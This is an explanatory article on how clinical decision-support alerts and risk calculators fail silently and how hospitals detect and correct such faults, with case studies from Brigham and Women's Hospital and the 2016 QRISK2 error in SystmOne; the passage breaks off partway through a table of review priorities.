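# Fallback procedures and late error correction in clinical decision support: what incidents and safety studies show

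## How clinical decision support works, fails and is backed up

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians warnings, scores or suggestions about a particular patient when they are making a decision. Most of it runs inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds the patient's history, test results and prescriptions. British hospitals usually call the EHR the electronic patient record.

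Many of these tools follow fixed rules that people wrote. Drug-safety alerts check a new order against the patient's allergies, other drugs and the usual dose range. Reminders prompt for care that is due, such as a mammogram or a blood test for someone on a long-term drug. Risk calculators use a published formula to turn a few facts, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, into a probability, typically of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Predictive scores also estimate risk, but with a machine-learning model fitted to many past records. Hospitals use them, for example, to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Image readers classify X-rays, mammograms or photographs of the retina. Language-model assistants, the newest kind, take a question or notes in ordinary prose and answer in prose, perhaps with a possible diagnosis or a comment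 on a treatment plan.

*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US evidence review, found moderately strong evidence that electronic ordering with decision support is associated with fewer medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents harm from drugs. The review also lists overdependence on alerts as one side effect of the technology. Clinicians who rely on the alerts may stop doing the checks themselves, so a fault can remove both the alert and the clinician's own check.

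### One allergy check, from record to screen

If a nurse records a patient's past reaction to penicillin by picking "penicillin" from a list, the record holds a code that software can compare with later orders. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018), a review of 69 articles, found that few systems could interpret allergy notes typed as free text. Free text causes a similar problem in orders. *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support* (2025), a safety checklist from ONC, the US government's health-technology office, warns that free-text orders trigger no automatic checks. An empty allergy field can mean either that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. The two Boston hospitals described in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* require staff to enter an allergy or state that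 there are none known.

The next part is the code mapping, a table that links the codes in a patient's record to the inputs a rule expects. If a doctor orders amoxicillin under a pharmacy product code, the software needs the table to identify the drug as a penicillin. Someone has to keep these tables current. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 faults from 14 US sites, including one caused by a missed update. A medical center had a reminder to check blood levels of carbamazepine, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. When a new brand, Equetro, entered the drug dictionary, nobody added it to the rule, so doctors whose patients took Equetro got no reminder. An analyst found the gap after noticing a dip in prescriptions of an older brand.

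The rule itself then compares the order with the allergy list. At the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital, the setting for Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, it distinguishes three degrees of match:

- **Definite:** the ordered drug is the recorded allergen.
- **Probable:** the two drugs differ but belong to the same class, as when a doctor orders codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy.
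- **Possible:** the two share only a wider allergen group, like the diuretic furosemide and the antibiotic Bactrim.

A match of any degree halts the order and opens a window on the prescriber's screen. The prescriber either accepts the warning or overrides it and picks a reason. Hospitals can make the warning a soft stop, which the prescriber can dismiss with a click, or a more forceful hard stop. ONC uses "hard stop" for a warning that requires a reason, while *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* adopts a classification in which a hard stop blocks the order altogether.

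In 2023 the Birmingham check fired 101,492 times, for 9,111 patients, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts. Fewer than one alert in ten was a definite match, and in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug before. Doctors there told the researchers informally that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason for overriding them. This is usually called alert fatigue, in which attention to warnings declines because most of them are irrelevant. It is much less clear whether the overrides harmed anyone. Légat and colleagues found only one study that reported outcomes, and in it overridden allergy alerts seldom led to harm.

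A failure in the allergy entry, mapping, rule or display can let an order go through without a warning. The prescriber sees the same screen when the check works and finds no conflict.

### Down, refusing a case, or wrong

A fallback path is the procedure clinicians follow when a tool is unavailable, rejects a case or can no longer be trusted. These three situations need different procedures and differ most in what the clinician can see.

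Everyone notices when the system is down. Hospitals call this downtime, whether or not it was planned. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025) recommends that hospitals keep enough paper forms in each patient area for eight hours of care, maintain a read-only copy of the record that refreshes at least hourly, and hold an unannounced drill at least once a year, because many organizations have staff who do not know how to work on paper. Paper forms don't check for allergies, so a prescriber or pharmacist has to read the allergy list. Once the system is back, staff must enter what they wrote on paper as coded data, or later checks will miss any allergy noted during the outage. Data in transit can also disappear "without any warning to users" if technicians restart the links between systems badly.

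When a tool refuses to give an answer, the refusal affects one patient at a time, and the rest of the clinic carries on as usual. For example, an image reader returns "ungradable" for a blurred photograph, or a calculator rejects a blood pressure outside its range. The clinician knows which patient has no answer. The clinic needs another route for that patient, such as a second photograph, a human reader or a referral. It also needs enough staff to handle the refusals, which create a lot of work if the tool turns away one patient in five.

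Silent failures are hard to detect because the system appears to work while its output is wrong or missing. In one case that Wright and colleagues collected, a hospital sent its imaging orders to an outside service, which returned advice on whether each scan was appropriate. A fault in the link stopped the advice for four days. Alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to none, and nobody complained. Automated monitoring caught the problem. The doctors ordering scans had no way to know there was an outage, because an order that triggers no alert looks the same whether or not the service is running.

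A silent failure is the only kind that gives staff no signal to switch to a fallback procedure, even if the hospital has an excellent one. Staff can see an outage, and a refusal comes with a message, but a wrong risk estimate of 8% looks exactly like a correct one. Language models make the problem worse in one respect, because their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. An issue brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that AI tools can produce plausible but clinically inappropriate output and that hospitals' existing safety systems may not capture it.

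False alarms are somewhat more likely to be noticed than missing alerts, because they annoy people. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine faults in the drug lists behind alerts and similar tools. One alert called for blood-level monitoring in patients who used cyclosporine only in their eyes, and doctors exposed the fault with comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" No such comments exposed another fault, which stopped a prompt to offer smokers treatment from appearing for those who used a nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray contains varenicline, which in tablet form helps people quit. One of the researchers found the fault after happening to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and deciding to check.

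To look for missing alerts more systematically, ONC recommends that hospitals monitor alert logs statistically and, after upgrades, try the rules on test patients in the live system. A daily count will show a fall from 1,000 alerts to zero, but it probably would not show that an alert had stopped appearing only for the few patients on a new brand of carbamazepine.

### The life of an error

Investigators can date the steps in an error of this kind. The table lists them, using an invented hospital as an example.

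| Step | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The fault begins to affect the output | 1 March: the laboratory changes its code for a kidney test. A dosing alert no longer finds the results and stops firing. |
| Detection | Somebody recognizes the fault | 1 June: a pharmacist asks why the alert has not appeared for weeks. |
| Containment | Staff stop the fault from affecting further patients | 1 June, evening: pharmacists begin checking kidney results by hand. |
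| Repair | Engineers correct the fault and test the correction | 8 June: the alert works with the new code. |
| Look-back review | Staff search for patients whose past care the fault may have affected, so that they can reassess and tell them | From 9 June: staff search the prescriptions written since 1 March. |

The detection delay, from onset to recognition, was 92 days here. On 10 April, during that period, a doctor prescribed the standard dose of a long-term drug to a man whose kidneys clear it slowly, and no alert appeared. The software was working again by 8 June, and the man was still taking the tablets. But the alert runs only when a doctor writes an order, so the repaired system would not flag him until his next prescription, which could be a year away. The look-back review would find him before then.

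In real cases, the order of the steps can change, and a hospital may well start recalling patients before the repair is ready. Containment often means disabling the tool, but that doesn't help when the fault is a missing alert. When a tool errs for only a few patients, disabling it also removes a working check for all the others. It can be hard to tell when a fault began. Of the 68 faults that Wright and colleagues analyzed, 37 had been there since the rule went live and 31 began later, often with a substantial delay before anyone noticed.

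Errors in machine-learning tools may have no single onset. *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how accuracy can drift as patients, equipment and staff change, and how a model that did well on its developers' data can do much worse on another hospital's patients. Such a model can be wrong too often even when it runs exactly as built, which leaves a look-back review without an obvious starting date.

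Health services already have procedures for the last step, finding and helping the patients affected. The *Guideline for Conducting a Look-back Review* (2022), from Ireland's Health Service Executive, applies when a number of people may have been exposed to a hazard and the service needs to find out who was harmed and how to care for them. The process starts with a preliminary assessment, followed by a risk assessment, an audit and a recall. NHS England's *National Patient Recall Framework* (2022) is similarly meant for establishing whether and how a problem affected patients, and for offering them information, treatment and support. Neither document limits its definition to software problems.

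### Errors on the clinician's side

The doctor in the invented example made an omission error, meaning that he failed to act because the system gave no warning. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system, as when a calculator suggests double the proper dose and the doctor prescribes it. Automation bias, the tendency to give a system's output more weight than it deserves, can lead to either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers the danger greatest when time is short, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a legal summary. The doctor's error suggests bias if the kidney result was on the screen and he would ordinarily have read it, because the missing alert then changed what he did. But not every omission error is evidence of bias, since a doctor who never checked such results would have had the alert as his only safeguard.

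Under US law, one criterion for exempting decision support from regulation as a medical device is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on it (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). This should help prevent commission errors but seems to offer little protection against omission errors, since a missing warning has no basis to review.

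The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Neither a high agreement rate nor a high override rate measures this. The 98.9% override rate in Birmingham could reflect sound judgment about poor alerts or dismissal by reflex, and Masud and colleagues leave both explanations open. A doctor can also have both alert fatigue and automation bias, dismissing every warning that appears but still assuming there is no problem when none does.

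### What each kind of evidence can establish

An incident review reconstructs a single failure. It is the best source on how and when the failure happened, who noticed it, and what staff did in the meantime, but it rarely includes the figures needed to calculate an error rate. A review may establish that a dozen patients received the wrong dose without showing how many thousands of times the tool ran correctly, or how often doctors make the same mistake unaided.

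Incident-report databases and case collections show which patterns recur, but they are poor guides to frequency. In the 68 US cases, 33 rules fired when they should not have and 18 failed to fire when they should. That ratio is unreliable because reporting was voluntary and users, who found 37 of the 68 faults, are much more likely to report a false alarm than a missing alert. Wright and colleagues considered classifying the cases by their effect on patients but had too little information. Evidence on AI tools is skewed further because researchers tend not to publish projects that failed, as Stogiannos and colleagues point out.

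System logs record how many alerts fired, so Masud and colleagues could calculate an override rate. But the logs omit alerts that should have fired and did not.

Unlike these sources, experiments can show whether wrong advice changes what clinicians do, and by how much. Researchers give clinicians cases with known answers, supply wrong advice to some of the clinicians, and compare the decisions. These experiments are less realistic than clinical practice because the patients are usually written cases or old images, the researchers choose how often the advice is wrong, and participants who know they are in a study may check more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift. Field trials use the tool with real patients and can measure whether those patients do better on average. They are less able to detect rare faults, which may not occur during the trial or may affect too few patients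 to change the average.

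## Brigham and Women's Hospital: alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used to run its outpatient clinics on record software it had written itself. When an alert malfunctioned, researchers there could read the source code, question the developers and check old backups, which is harder with a commercial product. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) used this access to reconstruct four failures. Two were silent and lasted more than two years each. The other two flooded doctors with wrong alerts, and users reported them almost at once.

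### The amiodarone reminder

Amiodarone treats abnormal heart rhythms. It commonly makes the thyroid underactive and sometimes overactive, so the hospital wants every patient who takes it to have a yearly blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). A reminder appeared in the record if the patient had been on amiodarone for at least a year and had no TSH result from the past year.

In February 2013 Adam Wright, the study's first author, was demonstrating the software for a comparison of several record systems and chose this reminder as his example. It failed to appear for several test patients who had taken the drug for more than a year without a TSH test. He and the staff who maintained the rules traced the fault to November 2009, when the drug's internal code had changed from 40 to 7099 but the rule still referred to code 40. The fault had gone undetected for 39 months and was fixed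 the day after it was found.

The problem went unnoticed for so long partly because reminders continued for patients who were already taking amiodarone in November 2009, whose records kept code 40. Only patients who started the drug after the change had code 7099, and they missed no reminders at first because the rule applied only after a year on the drug. The daily count of reminders therefore stayed normal until about November 2010, then fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them. During this decline, a doctor could have had one amiodarone patient who triggered the reminder and another who did not, with nothing on the screen to explain the difference.

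To estimate the shortfall, the researchers fitted a linear model to the daily counts from before and after the fault, with allowances for growth over time and for quiet weekends. They projected the model across the faulty period and subtracted what had actually happened:

33,293 expected firings − 23,519 actual firings = 9,774 missed firings

That is 29% of the expected total. Since almost nothing was missing in the first year, the missing share must have been well above 29% by the end. The estimate assumes that amiodarone prescribing followed its usual trend throughout, and the model provides no way to check this.

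### Lead tests for two-year-olds

After this discovery the team charted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and inspected the charts by eye. The one that stood out was for children aged 23 to 29 months with no lead result from the past six months. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. The alert's count dropped abruptly in 2009, went to zero and came back just as abruptly in 2011, while the matching alerts for children aged one, three and four continued as usual.

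The cause was hard to find. Staff who edited rules had to record each change in a separate database, which listed no change to this rule since 2006. The software also kept an automatic audit log that few people knew about. The log showed edits at around the right times, but because of a logging defect, the team could not tell what had changed or on which dates. The team then requested backup tapes from a month before and a month after the fault began, and compared the two copies of the rule.

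The later copy had two extra conditions, one for the child's sex and one for smoking status, but neither specified which values should match, such as "female" or "never smoked". The software treated a condition without values as false, so the rule could never fire. Wright and colleagues could not establish how the conditions got there, but they suspect that someone meant to edit a different rule, opened this one by mistake, and then tested only the rule they had intended to change.

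The alert was out of action for 850 days and, based on the model, failed to fire an estimated 176,708 times, or about 208 times a day. Someone eventually removed the two conditions, again without recording the change. The alert had been working again for roughly two years before anyone studied the fault, and no record shows whether the person who repaired it understood what had been wrong or for how long.

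### Missed firings and missed care

Both totals count alerts, not patients. The software regenerated its alerts whenever a new user opened a chart or somebody edited the chart, so one toddler's visit could produce several alerts. Wright and colleagues think the number of amiodarone patients affected was still large, but they did not count them, and they did not measure harm in any of the four cases.

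Some patients probably had the tests anyway. Massachusetts pediatricians may well know the lead law without a prompt, and the still-working alert for three-year-olds could have led to tests for some of the missed children about a year late. The effect on the other patients depends on how often doctors forget a test when the usual reminder is missing, which researchers have examined in experiments.

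The paper does not describe a look-back review. Repairing the amiodarone reminder served part of the same purpose, because the reminder returned for everyone still taking the drug and could prompt an overdue test. The repairs could not help patients who had stopped taking amiodarone, or children who had passed 29 months of age and no longer qualified for the lead alert, while the relevant alert was off.

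The consequences are better documented for another kind of message, the notifications that tell doctors about test results. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* draws on root-cause analyses of late diagnoses in the US Veterans Affairs health system. In some cases, staff had used radiology codes that were no longer active, which triggered no notification. In another, the system had no cutoff for abnormal values on a laboratory test, so it did not flag an abnormal result. A clinician who had chosen to be notified only of abnormal results missed it. The analyses start from known delays, so they can't show how often a missing notification does no harm.

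### Two failures that users reported

The third Brigham failure began with an upgrade. Programmers had cleaned up the code that processed reminders so that variables with the same name in different routines would not clash. They expected no effect on the reminders. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests, many of them duplicated. Across the system, 1,240,017 alerts fired, compared with the 380,835 that the model would have predicted. Many users complained immediately, and the hospital fixed the fault within a few days.

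The fourth involved an alert that suggests aspirin or another antiplatelet drug, which makes blood less likely to clot, for patients with coronary artery disease who are not taking one. The rule relied on a separate classification service to identify antiplatelet drugs. In 2012, after a server reboot, a database problem caused the service to list no drugs as antiplatelets. The alert then fired for patients with coronary disease even if they were already on aspirin. It fired 94,343 times in 19 days, compared with an expected 24,751. Users began to report the problem almost immediately, but the teams needed most of those 19 days to find the cause. The amiodarone fault went unreported for three years, but took only a day to fix once someone noticed it.

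The same kind of fault can stop an alert or make it fire needlessly, depending on where the broken code sits in the rule. In their later collection of 68 faults, Wright and colleagues point out that if a pharmacy changes a drug's code, the monitoring alert for that drug may stop. If the laboratory changes the code of the test the alert asks for, the alert may keep firing after the patient has had the test. When one hospital's laboratory renamed its thyroid test from TSH to TSH3, doctors got reminders to order a test they had just done. The Brigham's doctors had no such unwanted reminders to complain about, because the code that no longer matched was the drug's and the alert simply stopped.

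Complaints also have to reach someone who can act on them. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that end users at the Brigham often knew about malfunctions that its software developers and patient-safety leaders were mostly unaware of.

### How common such faults are

To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, the Brigham researchers emailed a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the executives (usually physicians) who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and 11 reported four or more a year. Twenty-four said they had learned of malfunctions from user reports, and only six mentioned reviewing data on how their decision support performed. None was totally confident that existing procedures would prevent or catch every malfunction before it reached users, and only two were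 very confident.

The sample was not representative. People with a malfunction to describe may have been more willing to answer, but nobody could report a fault they had not found. The survey is more useful for answering the objection that the Brigham's home-made software was to blame, because the researchers looked up the employers of 50 recent contributors to the mailing list and found that 49 used a commercial system.

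The 68 cases Wright and colleagues published in 2018 give a better idea of the causes. They came partly from 92 interviews at five health care organizations, and the researchers sorted them by what caused them, how they were discovered, when they began and how they affected the alert.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound design, but a mistake in building the rule | 14 | An analyst enters 10 instead of 16 as the lower age limit for chlamydia screening. |
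| Mistake in the design | 11 | A rule meant for all heparins lists only the unfractionated kind. |
| New code or term, rule not updated | 10 | The carbamazepine reminder omits the new brand Equetro. |
| Defect in the EHR software | 10 | An import routine scrambles diagnosis codes. |
| Move from one computing environment to another | 7 | An unfinished rule goes live along with a tested package. |
| New form or meaning of a value | 6 | The record starts to store weights in kilograms instead of pounds. |
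| Failure of an external service | 4 | A drug classification service stops working after maintenance. |
| Alert text that does not match the rule | 3 | The text mentions only the problem list, but the rule also uses diagnoses from visits. |
| Rule wrongly switched on or off | 2 | The person who switches on the flu-vaccine alert each year is on leave. |
| Shared component changed for another rule | 1 | An engineer edits a list of heart diagnoses and breaks a second rule that uses it. |

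In 16 of the cases, a code or value changed and the rule was not updated to match. These changes often happen outside the team that writes the rules, since the pharmacy and the laboratory usually control their own dictionaries. The collection's counts, including this one, are a poor guide to how often faults occur, and they leave out most faults that testing caught before launch.

### Testing for an alert that should appear

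The Brigham did not routinely run regression tests, which repeat old test cases after each change, including those for rules that nobody meant to touch. A test case for the lead alert could have been a fictional two-year-old with no lead result. The alert would have failed to appear after the stray edit, and a tester could have noticed the same day.

The amiodarone fault would have been harder to catch with a test patient. A test patient created before November 2009 would have had the old code, like the real patients, and would have kept passing the test. To find the fault, the tester would have had to prescribe the drug again under the new code, with a start date more than a year in the past. For such faults, Wright and colleagues recommend reliable communication between the people who change codes and the people who maintain the rules, and software that shows which rules a change will affect.

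Hospitals can also search the code lists directly. In their 2022 series on drug routes, Wright and colleagues describe alerts at several organizations that suggested a beta-blocker for heart patients. The alerts failed to fire for patients who used timolol eye drops for glaucoma, because the lists of beta-blockers included the drops, which contain a beta-blocker but are no substitute for the tablets. The researchers suggest searching for lists that mix forms of a drug that act on the whole body with forms that do not, because they have found that such lists are frequently wrong. They would also like engineers to be notified automatically when a new form of an existing drug enters the dictionary.

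Some tests have to run in the live system, because a rule can work in the test environment and fail in the live one. Several organizations in the 2018 study had to rebuild each rule by hand in every environment, and some had a policy against testing in the live one. An alternative is silent mode, in which the tool runs on real patients but shows its output only to the people checking it. *Development to implementation to evaluation* (2026) describes such a check before a trial of a machine-learning algorithm that sorts hospital patients into four groups. The team calculated the group separately for 25 patients and compared the results with the algorithm's. In four cases, vital signs were missing and the record system had filled in zeros, which the algorithm treated as real measurements when it assigned a group. The team added a rule that leaves such patients unclassified, and the results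 for a second batch of 25 patients all matched.

### Charting how often alerts fire

Tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. A chart of daily or monthly alert counts can reveal others, as it did with the lead alert, but a hospital with hundreds of alerts needs some way to decide which charts to review.

Statistical process control, a method from manufacturing, supplies one. The analyst plots the counts, draws a line at the average and adds limits on either side. On the standard chart for counts, the standard deviation is the square root of the average. An alert that averages 100 firings a month thus has a standard deviation of 10, and the usual limits of three standard deviations lie at 70 and 130. A month outside them is a signal. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, also used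 three tests for smaller shifts that persist:

- Two of three consecutive points lie more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side.
- Eight or more points in a row lie on one side of the average.
- Six or more points in a row steadily rise or fall.

They worked at Oregon Health and Science University, a 576-bed hospital in Portland with a commercial record system from Epic. One expert reviewed five years of counts for 226 alerts and picked out 21 that seemed odd. The researchers then investigated each with the analysts and pharmacy staff. Four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and nine remained unexplained, partly because the record system overwrote the old version of a rule whenever someone edited it.

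No user or analyst had identified any of the four before. Three were alerts that had stopped or nearly stopped. One steered doctors who ordered the anticoagulant enoxaparin toward a standard order set. It depended on a dummy entry in the drug list. When routine maintenance added the real entry in 2015, doctors chose that instead, and the alert fired fewer than ten times a month, down from at least 60. The second asked for a recent height in a blood-cancer clinic, where many drug doses depend on body size. It stopped because the clinic's department no longer existed in the software. The third was a flu-vaccine alert that nobody switched on for two seasons.

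The fourth fault followed an edit in 2010 that at least doubled how often a heart-drug alert fired, from about 200 times a month. The pharmacy specialists could not explain why. Users at the Brigham had reported spurious alerts quickly, but those numbered thousands a day. An extra 200 a month across a whole hospital apparently did not bother anyone enough to report it.

Only 154 of the 226 alerts had a history steady enough for control charts. The expert had marked 19 of these as odd, and the charts flagged 18 of the 19, a sensitivity of 95%. The charts also flagged 44 alerts that the expert had considered normal. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged alerts that the expert had marked as odd, was 18 out of 62, or 29%.

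Both percentages measure agreement with one person's reading of the graphs, not success at finding faults. Of the 18 alerts on which the charts and the expert agreed, Kassakian and colleagues confirmed three as malfunctions, explained seven as ordinary changes and could not classify eight. Nobody investigated the other 44 flagged alerts, so some of them may also have been faults. Counting only confirmed malfunctions, staff would check about 20 flagged alerts to find each one. The charts could not handle the fourth malfunction, the seasonal flu alert.

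Sixty-two flagged alerts in five years would mean about one check a month, but a live system would probably produce more signals, because this count includes each alert only once, however many times it crossed a limit. Each check can also mean searching edit records and change notices and then talking to several departments. Staff who usually find an ordinary explanation could develop alert fatigue themselves. Still, checking a week-old change should be easier than looking back as much as five years, as the Oregon researchers did.

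More elaborate statistical methods are available. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* summarizes a comparison in which six methods all found the known malfunctions in four test cases. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many false signals the methods would produce across hundreds of alerts.

Methods of this type are unlikely to find a rule that was wrong from the day it went live, because the faulty count becomes the baseline. More than half of the cases in the 2018 collection were of this kind. To find them, somebody has to compare the alert with individual patients' records. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight malfunctions in a single alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Most came from mistakes in design or building. The team traced the causes mainly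 through chart review and comments from clinicians, a level of scrutiny that few alerts get outside a trial.

Much recent monitoring work is about alerts that fire too often. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes a new alert that fired 1,866 times in five days. Several committees had reviewed the alert before it went live, but clinicians dismissed 91% of the firings, and the organization withdrew it within ten days of launch.

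*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening of about 1,500 alerts that interrupt the user at the Mayo Clinic, based on data from the first half of 2023. The team ranked the alerts by how often users had overridden them and found that 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. A panel of more than thirty specialists could then review the most overridden alerts in one session. One alert, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection, had surged in April 2023. Its logic had no errors and nobody had changed it. The clinic had ended universal masking around then, and the alert was interrupting bedside nurses who regarded infection surveillance as someone else's job. The team recommended showing it only to infection-control staff.

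The ranking is an efficient way to find alerts that waste clinicians' time. It would not have found the Brigham's lead-screening alert, because an alert that doesn't fire has no overrides to count.

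## QRISK2 in English general practice: a heart-risk calculator wrong since 2009

In April 2016 The Phoenix Partnership (TPP), which supplies record software to about a third of English general practices, found that the heart-risk calculator in its system was giving some patients the wrong score. Some of the errors went back to 2009. Unlike the missing alerts at the Brigham, which had left nothing in patients' charts, the wrong scores were still on record, so the health service could search for them. It organized a look-back review covering more than a quarter of a million people.

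### From a risk score to a statin

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. A score of 12% means that about 12 in 100 people with the same characteristics would be expected to have one in that time. The inputs include age, sex, ethnicity, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, weight, family history and diagnoses such as diabetes, kidney disease and rheumatoid arthritis. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* (2017), by the formula's developers, dates QRISK2 to 2008. They have recalibrated it every year since, and it now covers ages 25 to 84.

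General practitioners (GPs) use the score mainly to decide whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. In 2014 NICE, which issues treatment guidance in England, lowered the threshold from a ten-year risk of 20% to 10%. The GP is supposed to suggest lifestyle changes first and offer the drug if those fail or don't suit the patient. In 2016 the score also mattered for mildly raised blood pressure, which NICE recommended treating with drugs if the ten-year risk was above 20%. People who already have heart disease, and some other groups, should be treated as high risk without any calculation.

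Because of the thresholds, the size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. A patient who scores 3% instead of 5% gets the same advice, but one who scores 9% instead of 11% may not be offered a statin. In 2012 neither error would have affected the statin decision.

### Codes that did not reach the calculator

SystmOne, TPP's record system, could fill in the calculator from the patient's record, which saved the GP a lot of typing. This required a code mapping because QRISK2 used diagnoses coded in Read 2, one version of a British coding scheme, while SystmOne stored them in another version, CTV3. According to Digital Health News' *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that the tool had lacked some clinical codes even before it went into SystmOne, and that mistakes in mapping Read 2 to CTV3 had made the problem worse.

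TPP did not name the codes in its public statements, but a mapping fault could push a score either way. If the table omits a code that GPs use for rheumatoid arthritis, the calculator treats patients with that code as if they did not have the disease, and their scores come out too low. If the table links a code for a family history of diabetes to diabetes itself, the scores come out too high. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, confirmed that there had been both overestimates and underestimates, though MHRA (2016) gave no breakdown.

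QRISK2 can produce a plausible answer from incomplete data. *Cardiometabolic health, prescribed antipsychotics and health-related quality of life* describes how the online version replaces a missing test result with a value predicted from the patient's age, sex and ethnicity. That is reasonable when nobody has measured the patient's cholesterol. Diagnoses are harder to handle, because an empty box for diabetes can mean either that the patient doesn't have it or that the software failed to recognize the code.

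The formula was sound. David Geddes of NHS England explained in a June 2016 letter to practices, *In full*, that errors arose when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the record, or when a practice used the scores to search for high-risk patients. GPs got correct results if they cleared the form and entered everything by hand, or if they used the online calculator.

Anyone with access to SystmOne could therefore have tested the mapping by entering the same patient both ways and comparing the scores. The tester would have needed patients with each relevant condition, recorded under each of the codes that GPs use. A healthy non-smoker with no diagnoses would probably have produced matching scores despite the faulty mapping, because there were no disease codes to lose.

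### Seven years to find, two weeks to disable

None of the public accounts explains how TPP found the fault. According to Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016), the company reported it to the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), which then ran the health service's national data systems.

GP leaders said that pop-up messages in SystmOne had already been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months, as reported in Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. If so, somebody knew of a problem before April, and April may be when TPP recognized how large it was. LCBRU's *QRisk recalculation discussion* (2015), a page of working notes by researchers in Leicester, records that SystmOne's calculator had a single box for diabetes where the original separated types 1 and 2. The researchers were still trying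 to get a definitive list of the codes in use. Nothing connects this difference to the mapping fault, but the notes suggest that outsiders could not easily check how the calculator read a record.

Events moved quickly after TPP reported the fault:

| Date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 April | The MHRA learns of the fault. |
| 29 April | Practices learn the size of the error and receive early lists of patients to review. |
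| 11 May | The MHRA writes to practices, which are told to stop using the calculator. |
| Mid-May | TPP disables the calculator on the MHRA's instructions. |
| 9 June | The MHRA announces that the fault is fixed, and TPP contacts practices about their affected patients. |
| 16 and 29 June | HSCIC alerts practices on other record systems to patients who had moved to them. |

The calculator thus stayed available for about two weeks after the regulator knew of the fault. Pulse reported that the MHRA would examine whether it should have remained active for so long. GPs already had a good fallback in the online calculator, which used the same formula without the faulty mapping. When they opened the disabled tool, a message directed them to the online version. They had to enter the data themselves and could score only one patient at a time. That seems a modest inconvenience for two or three weeks,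 which makes the delay hard to justify.

TPP worked with HSCIC and the MHRA on new mappings, and told Pulse that the repaired tool had passed external validation. In late May the Department of Health told health service bodies to pause new contracts with TPP until the matter was resolved, according to Digital Health News' *TPP contracts under review while QRisk2 issue is resolved* (2016).

### 270,000 patients and a "low" risk

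TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. NHS England told Pulse that by March 2017 the figure was closer to 300,000. These totals may cover everyone who had received a wrong score, but they seem more likely to cover only patients whose records needed review. GPs across all systems generated about 8 million QRISK2 scores in 2023/24, according to a figure cited in Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns*. Even if GPs used QRISK2 much less before 2016, seven years of scoring in a third of practices should have covered far more than 100 patients per practice.

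The MHRA called the overall risk to the affected patients "low". TPP said that most scores were only slightly wrong and that only a "handful" of patients, whose scores the error had moved across a treatment threshold, would need to see their GP again. Neither published the number of patients whose scores had crossed a threshold, which is needed to judge the harm.

A low risk to each patient can still add up to a lot of illness. Suppose that one in ten of the 260,000 missed a statin they would otherwise have taken, and that ten years of treatment would have prevented a heart attack or stroke in 2 out of every 100 of them. Both rates are invented. A doctor could fairly call an extra risk of 2% over a decade low, yet among 26,000 people it would mean 520 heart attacks and strokes. The real total would be smaller if fewer people crossed the threshold or if they went untreated for only a year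 or two, but too little information is public to say by how much.

Wrong scores could also harm people who took statins they did not need. In May 2016, Grant Ingrams, a GP who helped to lead the British Medical Association's work on practice software, asked Pulse who would be responsible if a low-risk patient had taken a statin and suffered a side effect. William Beeby, another of the association's GPs, worried that patients who heard about the error would stop their tablets. The MHRA told patients to keep taking their medicines and to raise any questions at their next routine appointment.

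### Sorting patients for review

The early lists went back only to October 2015. For the full review, TPP built reports into SystmOne that recalculated each patient's risk with the repaired tool and compared the result with the score on record. NHS England's clinical directors defined four groups and ranked them by the likely consequences for the patient.

| Priority | Current treatment | Original score | New score |
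|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statin | Below 20% | 20% or more, or the patient has a condition that calls for a statin regardless of score |
| 2 | No statin | Below 10% | Between 10% and 20% |
| 3 | Statin | 10% or more | Below 10% |
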